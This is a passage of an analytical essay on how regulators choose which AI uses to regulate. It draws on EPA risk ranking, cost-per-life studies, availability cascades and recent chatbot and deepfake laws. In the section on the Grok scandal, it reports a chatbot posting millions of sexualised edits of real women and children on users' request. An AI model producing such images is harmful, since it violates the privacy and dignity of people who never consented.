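# Salience and risk in the choice of which AI uses to regulate

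## What regulatory attention, salience and risk are

Legislatures and agencies regulate artificial intelligence (AI) a few uses at a time. In one year they may take up faked videos of politicians, chatbots that children talk to, or software that screens job applicants. Staff, money and hearing time are short, so other uses have to wait. Scholars of risk regulation have long argued that public bodies choose badly, pursuing harms that people can easily picture and putting too little effort into bigger harms that few people picture. This argument predates current AI, and its best-known evidence comes from pollution regulation. Finding out whether it also applies to AI requires separating several things that people often mix together when they talk about "risk".

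### The terms

Regulatory attention is the effort that public bodies put into a subject. It shows in bills, laws, hearings, guidance, inspections, enforcement, staff and budgets, which do not always move together. Through the 1980s, Congress kept giving the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) new duties. Yet according to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the agency's operating budget, excluding the large cleanup funds and construction grants, fell from $1.7 billion in 1979 to $1.0 billion in 1983 and did not return to $1.7 billion until 1991 (all in 1982 dollars).

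Salience is how readily a harm comes to mind for the public, the press and officials, whatever its size. It matters because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use this heuristic to explain how a belief about a danger can grow stronger as people repeat it. A salient harm can also be a large one, so heavy attention to a frightening subject is not evidence of a mistake until someone has estimated the risk.

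Risk is the probability of a harm times its severity and the number of people exposed. Suppose a million people use a product and one in a thousand of them loses $100 to it each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying $100 million has the same expected loss, but it calls for separate treatment because it causes no measurable harm in most years and may do irreparable damage when it happens.

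Definitions of risk also differ in which harms they count. Kuran and Sunstein limit risk to the probability of death or illness in people or animals. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) also includes damage to ecosystems, the economy and the quality of life. This wider definition suits software better, since much of the harm it causes is stolen data, lost money and services that stop working.

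A subject is neglected if it gets less public effort than is worthwhile, given what general law and private incentives already do. It is not neglected just because it has no statute of its own.

### Three technologies behind the products

The claim that regulators neglect a technology sounds most plausible when the technology works out of public sight, as coding agents, model supply chains and orchestration tooling do.

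A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software, with access to files, commands and often live systems. It works in a loop in which the model reads the task and some of the code and proposes a command, an ordinary program runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. For example, if an online shop's checkout page rejects a valid discount code, the owner can describe the fault to a coding agent. The agent finds and rewrites the faulty lines and runs the shop's tests. If she has allowed it, the agent also publishes the repair to the live site, though the same access would let it delete her customer records.

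A model supply chain is the path by which training data, model weights and fine-tuned versions pass from their makers through hosting sites to users. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. For example, a dentist might buy a program that turns her dictation into patient notes. The seller built it on a model that a stranger had fine-tuned from a large company's free speech model and uploaded to a hosting site. The dentist knows only the seller, and she has no practical way to notice if someone along the way tampered with the weights.

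Orchestration tooling is the software that connects models to tools, data and each other. It includes frameworks, in which developers lay out the steps of a task; protocols, which give models and tools a common format for requests; connectors to particular services; and gateways, which can log or block the traffic. An office worker who asks an assistant to find a free hour with a client and send the invitation relies on this software without knowing it. The model only produces text. Connectors log in to the calendar and the mailbox with the worker's credentials and carry out the instructions in that text, so the damage a mistaken or malicious request can do depends largely on how the connectors are set up.

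The three overlap. A coding agent uses its tools through orchestration software and may download a model from a hosting site during a job.

### Priorities and assessed risk at the EPA

In 1986 Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, asked his staff to compare the risks of the major environmental problems. The result was EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), still the standard example given for the view that government effort follows public worry. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). About 75 career managers and experts divided the field into 31 problems, roughly along the lines of existing programmes. Over about nine months, four work groups ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage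 and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. Nobody tried to combine the four rankings. No problem ranked near the top in all four, or near the bottom in all four.

The staff then set these rankings beside the agency's effort and beside opinion polls that the Roper Organization had taken between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, printed the comparison in EPA Journal (1987), with 15 environmental risks in the public's order of concern. Some of the widest gaps look like this:

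| Problem | Staff ranking of risk | Public's rank, out of 15 | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1 (as "chemical waste disposal") | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the staff's estimates of risk. He attributed this partly to Congress, which wrote increasingly specific duties into law, and partly to petitioners, who each wanted one thing and had no interest in what else the agency could do with the same money. Old programmes also had the data to justify their budgets, while little data existed on new problems.

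Allen reported that 76 percent of those interviewed in polls called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, while only 16 percent thought toxic waste lay close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. People seem to have known that the danger was local but wanted action anyway, and Allen did not treat this as simple error. Experts were estimating the total harm to the nation, and the task force had deliberately ignored whether people choose a risk, whether they can control it and whether someone is to blame for it. Most people care about these things, so the public was judging something other than total harm.

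The staff rankings were informed judgements, and Morgenstern admitted that the data behind them were worse than he had hoped. For toxic air pollutants, the staff had decent figures on about 30 chemicals and little or nothing on hundreds or perhaps thousands of others, so they had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or just a small sample. The two insiders also classify accidental releases of toxic chemicals differently. Morgenstern lists them among the high risks that got little effort, while Allen's table puts them in the mixed or medium-to-low group.

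In 1990 the EPA Science Advisory Board, through a committee of 39 outside experts, found further faults in the list of 31 items. The list mixed pollutants with sources of pollution and groups of people exposed, which made comparisons unreliable, and it left out habitat loss. The board's health subcommittee doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately. The board still agreed that the agency's resources bore little relation to the risks. GAO repeated the point in 1991, but it relied on these two exercises, so its report is not a third piece of evidence.

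A more basic difficulty is that the staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency had worked hard on it. Morgenstern thought this was probably true of industrial and municipal water pollution, where cutting the effort might bring the risk back. He thought hazardous waste was different, since the risk there looked low even without a long history of spending. There is a fair case that the EPA's priorities diverged from assessed risk in the 1980s, but it is unclear how much of the divergence was a mistake.

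### What a year of life costs

Economists have compared safety measures by their cost per year of life saved. If one measure saves a year of life for a few thousand dollars and another for a few million, moving money from the second to the first should save more lives at no extra cost. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccination to emission controls, and converted them as far as possible to a common basis. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for toxic substance control, which is nearly 150 times the medical figure.

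In a 1996 follow-up, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that allocating the money spent on 185 of the measures better would save about 60,200 more lives a year. Graham later spoke of "statistical murder", and witnesses before Congress cited the figure as an assessment of federal regulation.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, checked the sources and found that many of the costly rules had never existed. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she reports that nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 study were controls on toxic substances, and that no agency ever put any of the nine into effect. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, was never proposed. The EPA had implemented 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. Thirty-one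 of the 90 were bans on asbestos products; the agency never imposed ten of them, and a court struck down the other 21.

This matters for the arithmetic because money that isn't being spent can't be reallocated. Tengs told the Senate that the follow-up had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. Heinzerling reasoned that, since 79 of the environmental measures had never taken effect, the authors must have treated at least 59 of them as implemented to some degree.

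Her other objections are to how the studies measured costs and benefits. Some measures are listed more than once at very different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants, for example, cost $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another. The studies count only one benefit, preventing early death. They also discount future years of life at 5 percent a year, so a year saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This greatly reduces the estimated benefit of measures to prevent cancer, which tends to develop decades after exposure.

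In reply, Tengs told the Senate that experts consulted for the study thought firms might follow some controls to some degree without any rule. Heinzerling found it hard to believe that companies would volunteer for measures costing millions of dollars per life, and said that Tengs and Graham had never disclosed which measures they meant. Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, maintained the main claim that shifting resources to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money. According to Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Tengs also argued that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, that a national panel on cost-effectiveness supported discounting, and that toxin controls prevent so few deaths that discounting hardly changes their standing.

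Tengs and Heinzerling were closer on one point than their quarrel suggests. Tengs rejected the use that others had made of her figures, telling the senators, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system." Heinzerling read the underlying dissertation as showing that more than half of the possible gain lay in medicine and less than 2 percent could come from rearranging the EPA's own rules.

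So the medians show how widely the cost of safety varies among the options analysts have studied. They are poor evidence that regulators focus on the wrong harms. Agencies had often rejected the most expensive controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, which is some evidence against that idea. *Unfinished Business*, despite its guesswork, addresses the question more directly.

### Where another unit of effort removes most harm

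An agency cannot decide how to divide its budget from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one, because regulators can do little about some large harms and can quickly reduce some smaller ones. Morgenstern conceded that his colleagues had compared risks without considering how controllable they were. The EPA Science Advisory Board's first recommendation was to target the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, which may not lie with the greatest risks.

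In an invented example, domain A causes 100 units of harm, which *a* units of regulatory effort reduce to 100·exp(−0.02*a*). Domain B causes 60 units of harm, which *b* units of effort reduce to 60·exp(−0.2*b*). Each unit of effort therefore removes about 2 percent of the remaining harm in A or about 18 percent in B. The regulator has 10 units of effort to allocate.

Dividing the 10 units in proportion to risk gives A 6.25 and B 3.75. The best division depends on how much a little more effort would remove in each place, which is 2·exp(−0.02a) per unit in A and 12·exp(−0.2b) in B. The rate in B starts six times higher, so effort should go there first, until the two rates are equal. Setting them equal gives 0.2b − 0.02a = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. With a + b = 10, the solution is a ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ 9.05.

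| Division of 10 units | Effort on A | Effort on B | Harm left in A | Harm left in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to risk | 6.25 | 3.75 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 116.6 |
| Best division | 0.95 | 9.05 | 98.1 | 9.8 | 107.9 |
| Everything on B | 0 | 10 | 100.0 | 8.1 | 108.1 |

The proportional split leaves about 117 units of harm, and the best split leaves about 108. Ignoring the larger risk does almost as well as the best split.

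No other division of the 10 units would have left less harm than this one. But an auditor who later compared remaining risk with effort, as the EPA's staff did in 1987, would find that A has ten times the remaining harm of B and received about a tenth of the effort, so the effort would look badly misallocated.

This does not mean that regulators should always prefer the smaller risk. With 100 units instead of 10, the best plan would give about 83 to A, because B would soon have little harm left to remove. If A responded to effort as readily as B does, the best division of the 10 units would be 6.3 for A and 3.7 for B, almost exactly the proportional one. The best division depends on the response rates, which nobody has measured for most AI harms.

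Morgenstern had no such measurements either. He suspected that the first steps in any neglected high-risk area achieve a lot for the money, because research, public education and drafting laws cost little, so he favoured moving funding towards high risks that received little effort. His guess is reasonable, but Domain A is an example of a case where it is wrong.

### A test of neglect

The same reasoning gives a test for a real domain. In the example, the value of one more unit of effort is the remaining harm multiplied by the rate at which effort removes it. The remaining harm depends on how much there was to begin with, how much specific rules have already removed, and how much everything else has removed. These three quantities and the rate each need their own evidence, so there are four questions to answer about coding agents, model supply chains and orchestration tooling.

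1. How large are the harm and the exposure? This takes in the number of people and systems within reach, the record of incidents, and a separate estimate for rare, very large losses. A frightening demonstration shows that a harm is possible, but its frequency is another matter.

2. Which AI-specific rules exist? Binding duties that someone enforces count for more here than a mention in a strategy paper.

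3. What do general law and private incentives already do? Contract, negligence, data protection and computer-crime law apply to AI without naming it, and firms have their own reasons to avoid disasters. Those reasons have limits, which Heinzerling pointed out for pollution: a company that pays for prevention cannot collect most of the benefit when the benefit goes to others. A firm has every reason to stop a coding agent from wiping its own database. It has less reason to protect strangers who will later run the code.

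4. What gap remains, and would public effort close it at a reasonable cost? The cost includes what firms spend on compliance as well as what the agency spends.

A domain can fail the test at any of these points. Suppose a third domain, C, starts with 100 units of harm and has no AI-specific rules, but liability and firms' own precautions remove 80 units. If effort works as well in C as in domain B, the first unit of effort removes harm at a rate of 4 in C and 12 in B. A regulator should put about five and a half units of effort into B before putting any into C, despite the lack of AI-specific rules in C.

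## How a vivid harm becomes a demand for law

Legislators respond to the harms they hear about from constituents, reporters and colleagues. They seldom calculate where more effort would remove the most harm. Psychologists have studied how individuals come to see something as dangerous, and legal scholars have used their findings to explain how whole countries do.

### How people judge a danger

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the availability heuristic, tested it on questions whose answers could be checked. In *Availability* (1973), they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. Yet 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, because words that begin with K come to mind faster than words like "acknowledge". In another test,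 they used lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 99 people judged whether their list had more men or women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

The shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, such as fame or a recent shock. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate deaths from various causes. People thought accidents killed about as many as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many.

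Slovic later showed that frequency is only part of what people mean by risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the effects are immediate. These qualities fell into two main groups. One, which he called dread, included lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair sharing of risks and benefits. The other included being new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show effects. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' ratings of risk, by contrast, followed expected yearly deaths. On a list of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

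Those surveys predate today's AI, but they suggest why some AI harms alarm people more than others. A schoolgirl whose photograph a stranger turns into pornography did not choose the harm and cannot control it, which is close to dread as Slovic described it. Tampered model weights are new and invisible, so on his second scale they ought to worry people too. But people can't fear a hazard they haven't heard of, and probably few have heard of this one.

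### How worry spreads

Kuran and Sunstein add two social forces to the heuristic, because individual psychology does not explain why millions of people make the same mistake in the same month. The first is the informational cascade, in which people who know little about a danger treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Suppose a legislator hears that a chatbot has harmed a boy and backs a bill. A second legislator, who knows no more, assumes that the first has looked into it and backs the bill too. A third now sees two apparently informed colleagues. Each legislator behaves sensibly, but even when ten agree, their agreement rests on one person's information.

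In a reputational cascade, people may keep their doubts but stop voicing them, because they want approval or fear blame. A legislator who thinks a bill is useless may vote for it to avoid explaining a vote against it to a bereaved parent. Because he stays silent, others who might have shared his doubt don't hear it. An availability cascade combines both processes, usually after a striking event. As more people speak of the danger, examples come to mind more easily, and the danger seems even more likely.

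Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may work in government, the press, a charity or a company, and their motives may be selfish or generous. Environmental groups point to disasters, while companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards. Such campaigns can do good by forcing officials to deal with a problem they have ignored for years. Public alarm can also arise without a cascade, as when millions of people hear of the same plane crash and each independently concludes that flying is dangerous.

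Mark Granovetter, a sociologist, showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much a chain of this kind can depend on one person. When his model is applied to a legislature, each member has a threshold, the number of supporters she must see before she backs a bill. If *s* members support the bill now, its supporters in the next round are those whose threshold is *s* or lower. The process stops when a round adds no supporters.

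Suppose each of ten legislators has a threshold, the number of supporters a bill must have before she will back it, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The member with threshold 0 backs the bill unprompted. Her support brings in the member with threshold 1, those two bring in the member with threshold 2, and after ten rounds all ten support the bill. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first member would still back the bill, but nobody would follow a single supporter, so support would stop at one. An outside supporter, such as a well-known campaigner or a neighbouring state that has already passed the bill, can restart the process if every member counts it as one more supporter.

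| Thresholds | Supporters after each round | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9, with one outside voice | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 10 |

Nine of the ten members are identical in the two chambers, and the average threshold is 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second. Yet someone who saw only the results would think the first chamber was alarmed and the second indifferent. Counts of AI laws are ambiguous in the same way, since a dozen laws on one harm and none on another may reflect either a large difference in concern or a small difference in who moved first.

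### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. It stood beside an abandoned waterway where the Hooker Chemical Company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years. Tests then found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening.

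Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read frightening stories in the local paper, took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. She urged her neighbours to report every possible symptom to doctors and officials. Later she and other campaigners decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to stay in the news. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

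Early in 1980 a study for the Justice Department found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before peer review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Other scientists later rejected the study, but at the time anyone who questioned such figures risked being accused of a cover-up. The governor appointed a panel of experts, who endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but their conclusion had no noticeable effect. One would expect this if concern for reputation, as well as ignorance, was driving the alarm, because people who already have doubts don't need better data and may still be afraid to speak.

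President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families from Love Canal in May 1980. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Waste sites have stayed near the top of Americans' environmental worries ever since, which helps explain why they ranked first in the EPA's 1987 comparison. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents, and conclude that nobody has proved the site was a significant danger to anyone.

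Their reading is open to several objections. The EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned waste before the publicity of 1978, as they acknowledge, so the alarm helped to pass something that officials wanted anyway. The governor and the president also had to decide before most of the reassuring studies existed. And a few hundred families are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation.

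A second example, the apple pesticide Alar, is disputed. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim, demand for apples collapsed, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. A United Nations panel thought even that too high. But two public-health scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the campaign had rested on solid science. A risk of one in 250,000 is still four times the one in a million that the EPA has often used as its threshold for a negligible cancer risk. So the campaigners may have had a reason to want Alar off the market even if they exaggerated the risk sixtyfold.

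Kuran and Sunstein write that their argument does not depend on any single example, which is fair for the mechanism they describe. The claim that cascades often produce bad law is harder to establish, because it requires cases in which the alarm was clearly wrong, and their two best-documented cases were still in dispute a decade or more later.

### Which AI risks the news covers

If salience drives law, the news should give some idea of which AI harms are salient. Two 2025 studies by the same team measured this. The researchers took English-language articles from GDELT, a database of online news, covering January 2022 to October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find and sort the harms each article described.

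*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. An article could count under several headings.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
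| Content safety (child abuse material, sexual images, violent content) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These are six of the team's twelve categories. The team left out the other six because GPT-4o missed too many of the examples that human readers had put in them. One omitted category covers system and operational risks, including poor performance and disruption of services. Many failures of coding agents and orchestration tooling would belong in that category, so the figures can't be used to tell whether journalists neglect such failures.

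*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses a different list of seven categories, which GPT-4o applied much better. The share of articles that mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25 percent in Israel to 45 percent in South Africa. Misuse by malicious actors, which includes cyberattacks, appeared in 31 to 39 percent. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked last, at 9.3 percent, and privacy and security ranked second to last.

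The two studies share a team, a database and a period, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both leave out most of the articles the researchers identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, and both count articles rather than readers. With those limits, their results fit poorly with a simple link between coverage and law. Sexual images fall under content safety, which accounted for 8 percent of articles in the first study. Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot falls largely under the least-covered heading in the second. Yet some of the most prominent AI laws of 2026 address these two subjects. Coverage may have shifted after the samples end in October 2024, and a few cases with a named victim may move legislators more than thousands of articles about jobs.

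### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant over weeks or months of conversation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots that spring, and California passed one in October.

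Chatbot legislation then spread quickly. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by 1 July, out of 109 state AI laws of all kinds. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports close to 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen laws. The year before, chatbot bills made up 3.8 percent of the 210 bills from 42 states tracked in Gluck, Do and Rice's *The State of State AI* (2025). That tally covered only bills likely to affect private companies, so its share is not directly comparable with Brennen's.

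Most of the new laws build on those of California and New York, which require operators to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Democrats fully controlled six of the 14 states and Republicans eight. A threshold model predicts the pattern of two early movers followed by many imitators. The same pattern would appear if legislators in the 14 states had read about the same deaths, reached the same view separately and borrowed a text to save time. Only the threshold process would be a cascade by Kuran and Sunstein's definition, and a count of laws cannot show which process occurred.

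Legislators who wanted to pass an AI law in 2026 also had a legal reason to choose this subject, besides any public alarm. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome, but the order listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks that chatbots would probably have attracted attention anyway, and that the exemption may have reduced the order's chilling effect.

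The number of AI laws enacted by states fell slightly, from 121 by 1 July 2025 to 109 a year later, while the share about chatbots grew. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared from the agenda, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much weaker one. But states passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI and 28 on data centres, many of them concerned with electricity bills, so they evidently also respond to concerns other than children's deaths.

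### Grok and the AI Omnibus

The second case developed faster, and better figures are available for it. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and it has a public account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit real photographs to undress women and children, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests then rose sharply.

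Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The three *New York Times* journalists had AI models sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had posted just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children. Its count included people in swimwear or underwear. It also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by about a fifth either way. Neither group counted how many of the people shown had consented.

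X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok's own app and website stayed open for private use. Indonesia and Malaysia had already restricted access to Grok over the weekend of 10 January, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation.

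When the scandal broke, the European Union (EU) was already considering a bill that had to pass by summer, and supporters of a ban on sexual deepfakes could attach the ban to it. The European Commission had proposed this bill, the AI Omnibus, six weeks earlier, on 19 November 2025. It amended the EU's AI Act, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) recounts that the EU separated these amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026.

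By 4 February Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among a growing group of countries in favour of doing so, "prompted by the Grok scandal", in the words of Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*. He added that legal constraints might prevent it. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release from March, records 569 votes to 45 for a position that included the ban. In June the Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sets out the main changes:

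| Rule in the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
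| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Under the ban, providers may not sell a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. People and firms that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

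For adults, the ban applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. A separate ban on child abuse material has its own definition. The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expressly excludes partly nude pictures of adults in which intimate parts do not show. Many of the January requests were for bikinis, so many of the pictures that caused the scandal would probably still be lawful under this rule. Legislators who were only reacting to the news would be unlikely to have excluded such pictures, which suggests that the drafting process tempered their response.

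### Whether the quick laws were a mistake

In both cases, a vivid harm led to law within months. This speed fits the theory of salience, but a well-informed regulator would also act quickly if the harm were severe, the law had a gap and the remedy were cheap. The four questions used to test for neglect can also test for excess.

The Grok case easily qualifies by size. Even the lower estimate is 1.8 million images in nine days, and many of the people shown were private individuals who had taken no part in the game. There was also a gap in the law, though its size is disputed. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that existing EU law, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly addressed how platforms spread such images, and that the ban would reach the companies whose systems make them. Some officials were less sure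 that Europe needed a new rule. European Newsroom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the Parliament that the AI Act's existing prohibitions could be relevant.

Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge (2026), in *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, list four EU laws that bear on this kind of abuse. They consider the DSA's duties on systemic risk particularly well suited to its structural causes, but find that the EU has yet to realise that potential through implementation and enforcement. If they are right, part of the problem was weak enforcement, which another statute does not fix. Enforcement is also a weakness of the new ban. The day before it took effect, The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a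 proper framework to enforce it.

The remedy does seem to resemble domain B in the earlier example, where a little effort removes a lot of harm. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that most large general-purpose systems already had safeguards against such images, and the number of images fell sharply once X restricted the tool. But X made those changes in January, under pressure from the public and from investigators using older laws, so the ban's benefit is limited to what it prevents elsewhere or later.

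The case for the chatbot laws is harder to judge. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, found in a 2025 survey that about seven in ten teenagers had tried an AI companion. The lawsuits allege the gravest possible harm to a few children, but they don't show how common it is, and many lonely or depressed teenagers would seek out a chatbot whether or not it made them worse. The laws also vary widely in the burden they impose. Requiring a notice that the user is talking to a machine imposes almost none. Tennessee, by Engine's account, made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Engine has an interest in making such laws sound extreme, but even a milder version would be far more burdensome than a notice.

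Misallocation also requires that something more valuable was displaced. The EU's postponement is not an example, even though one act banned a scandalous use and delayed the rules for high-risk systems that affect people's jobs and schooling. The Commission proposed the delay before the scandal, for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, and the ban took no time from those rules. The case for displacement is stronger in the American states, where chatbot laws multiplied while discrimination laws collapsed. Yet Colorado's law had faced industry opposition and a federal lawsuit, which would have weakened it in any year. Showing that chatbots crowded it out would require evidence that the same legislators or staff dropped one subject for the other.

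### Whose judgement should count

Even with perfect figures, people would disagree about what to do with them. Slovic thought the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' because it includes consent, control and fairness as well as deaths. On that view, a society may reasonably spend more to prevent a harm that strangers impose on children than to prevent an equal harm that adults accept for themselves. Frederick Allen had made a similar allowance for the public's fear of toxic waste in the EPA's comparison.

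Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, took the defence further with Slovic and two colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's factual beliefs about danger follow their ideas of a good society. People who value equality and solidarity tend to worry that guns will cause deaths, while people who value self-reliance tend to worry that gun control will leave the innocent defenceless. On this view, a dispute over risk is partly a dispute over how to live. Experts who dismiss one side as irrational are making a political decision without admitting it, and a plan to shield regulators from public opinion, such as Kuran and Sunstein's, would hide that decision from voters.

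Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture works through the ordinary sources of error rather than replacing them. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments affect their view of the facts, but neither habit makes a belief true. He argued that a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes. He and Kuran had already accepted in 1999 that informed citizens might reasonably depart from a ranking of risks by numbers alone.

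Sunstein's argument is stronger where questions of value can be separated from questions of fact, and with chatbots they partly can. How much extra weight a child's safety deserves is a question of value, and legislators of both parties answered it similarly. They split over age checks and parental supervision, which Republican-backed bills were more likely to make strict. Kahan's account fits that split well, since the disagreement is partly about the authority of parents. Whether a reminder that the chatbot is not human makes a suicidal teenager any safer is a question of fact. Caring more about the child does not help to answer it, but it does make a wrong answer more serious.

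## How organised interests decide which harms regulators hear about

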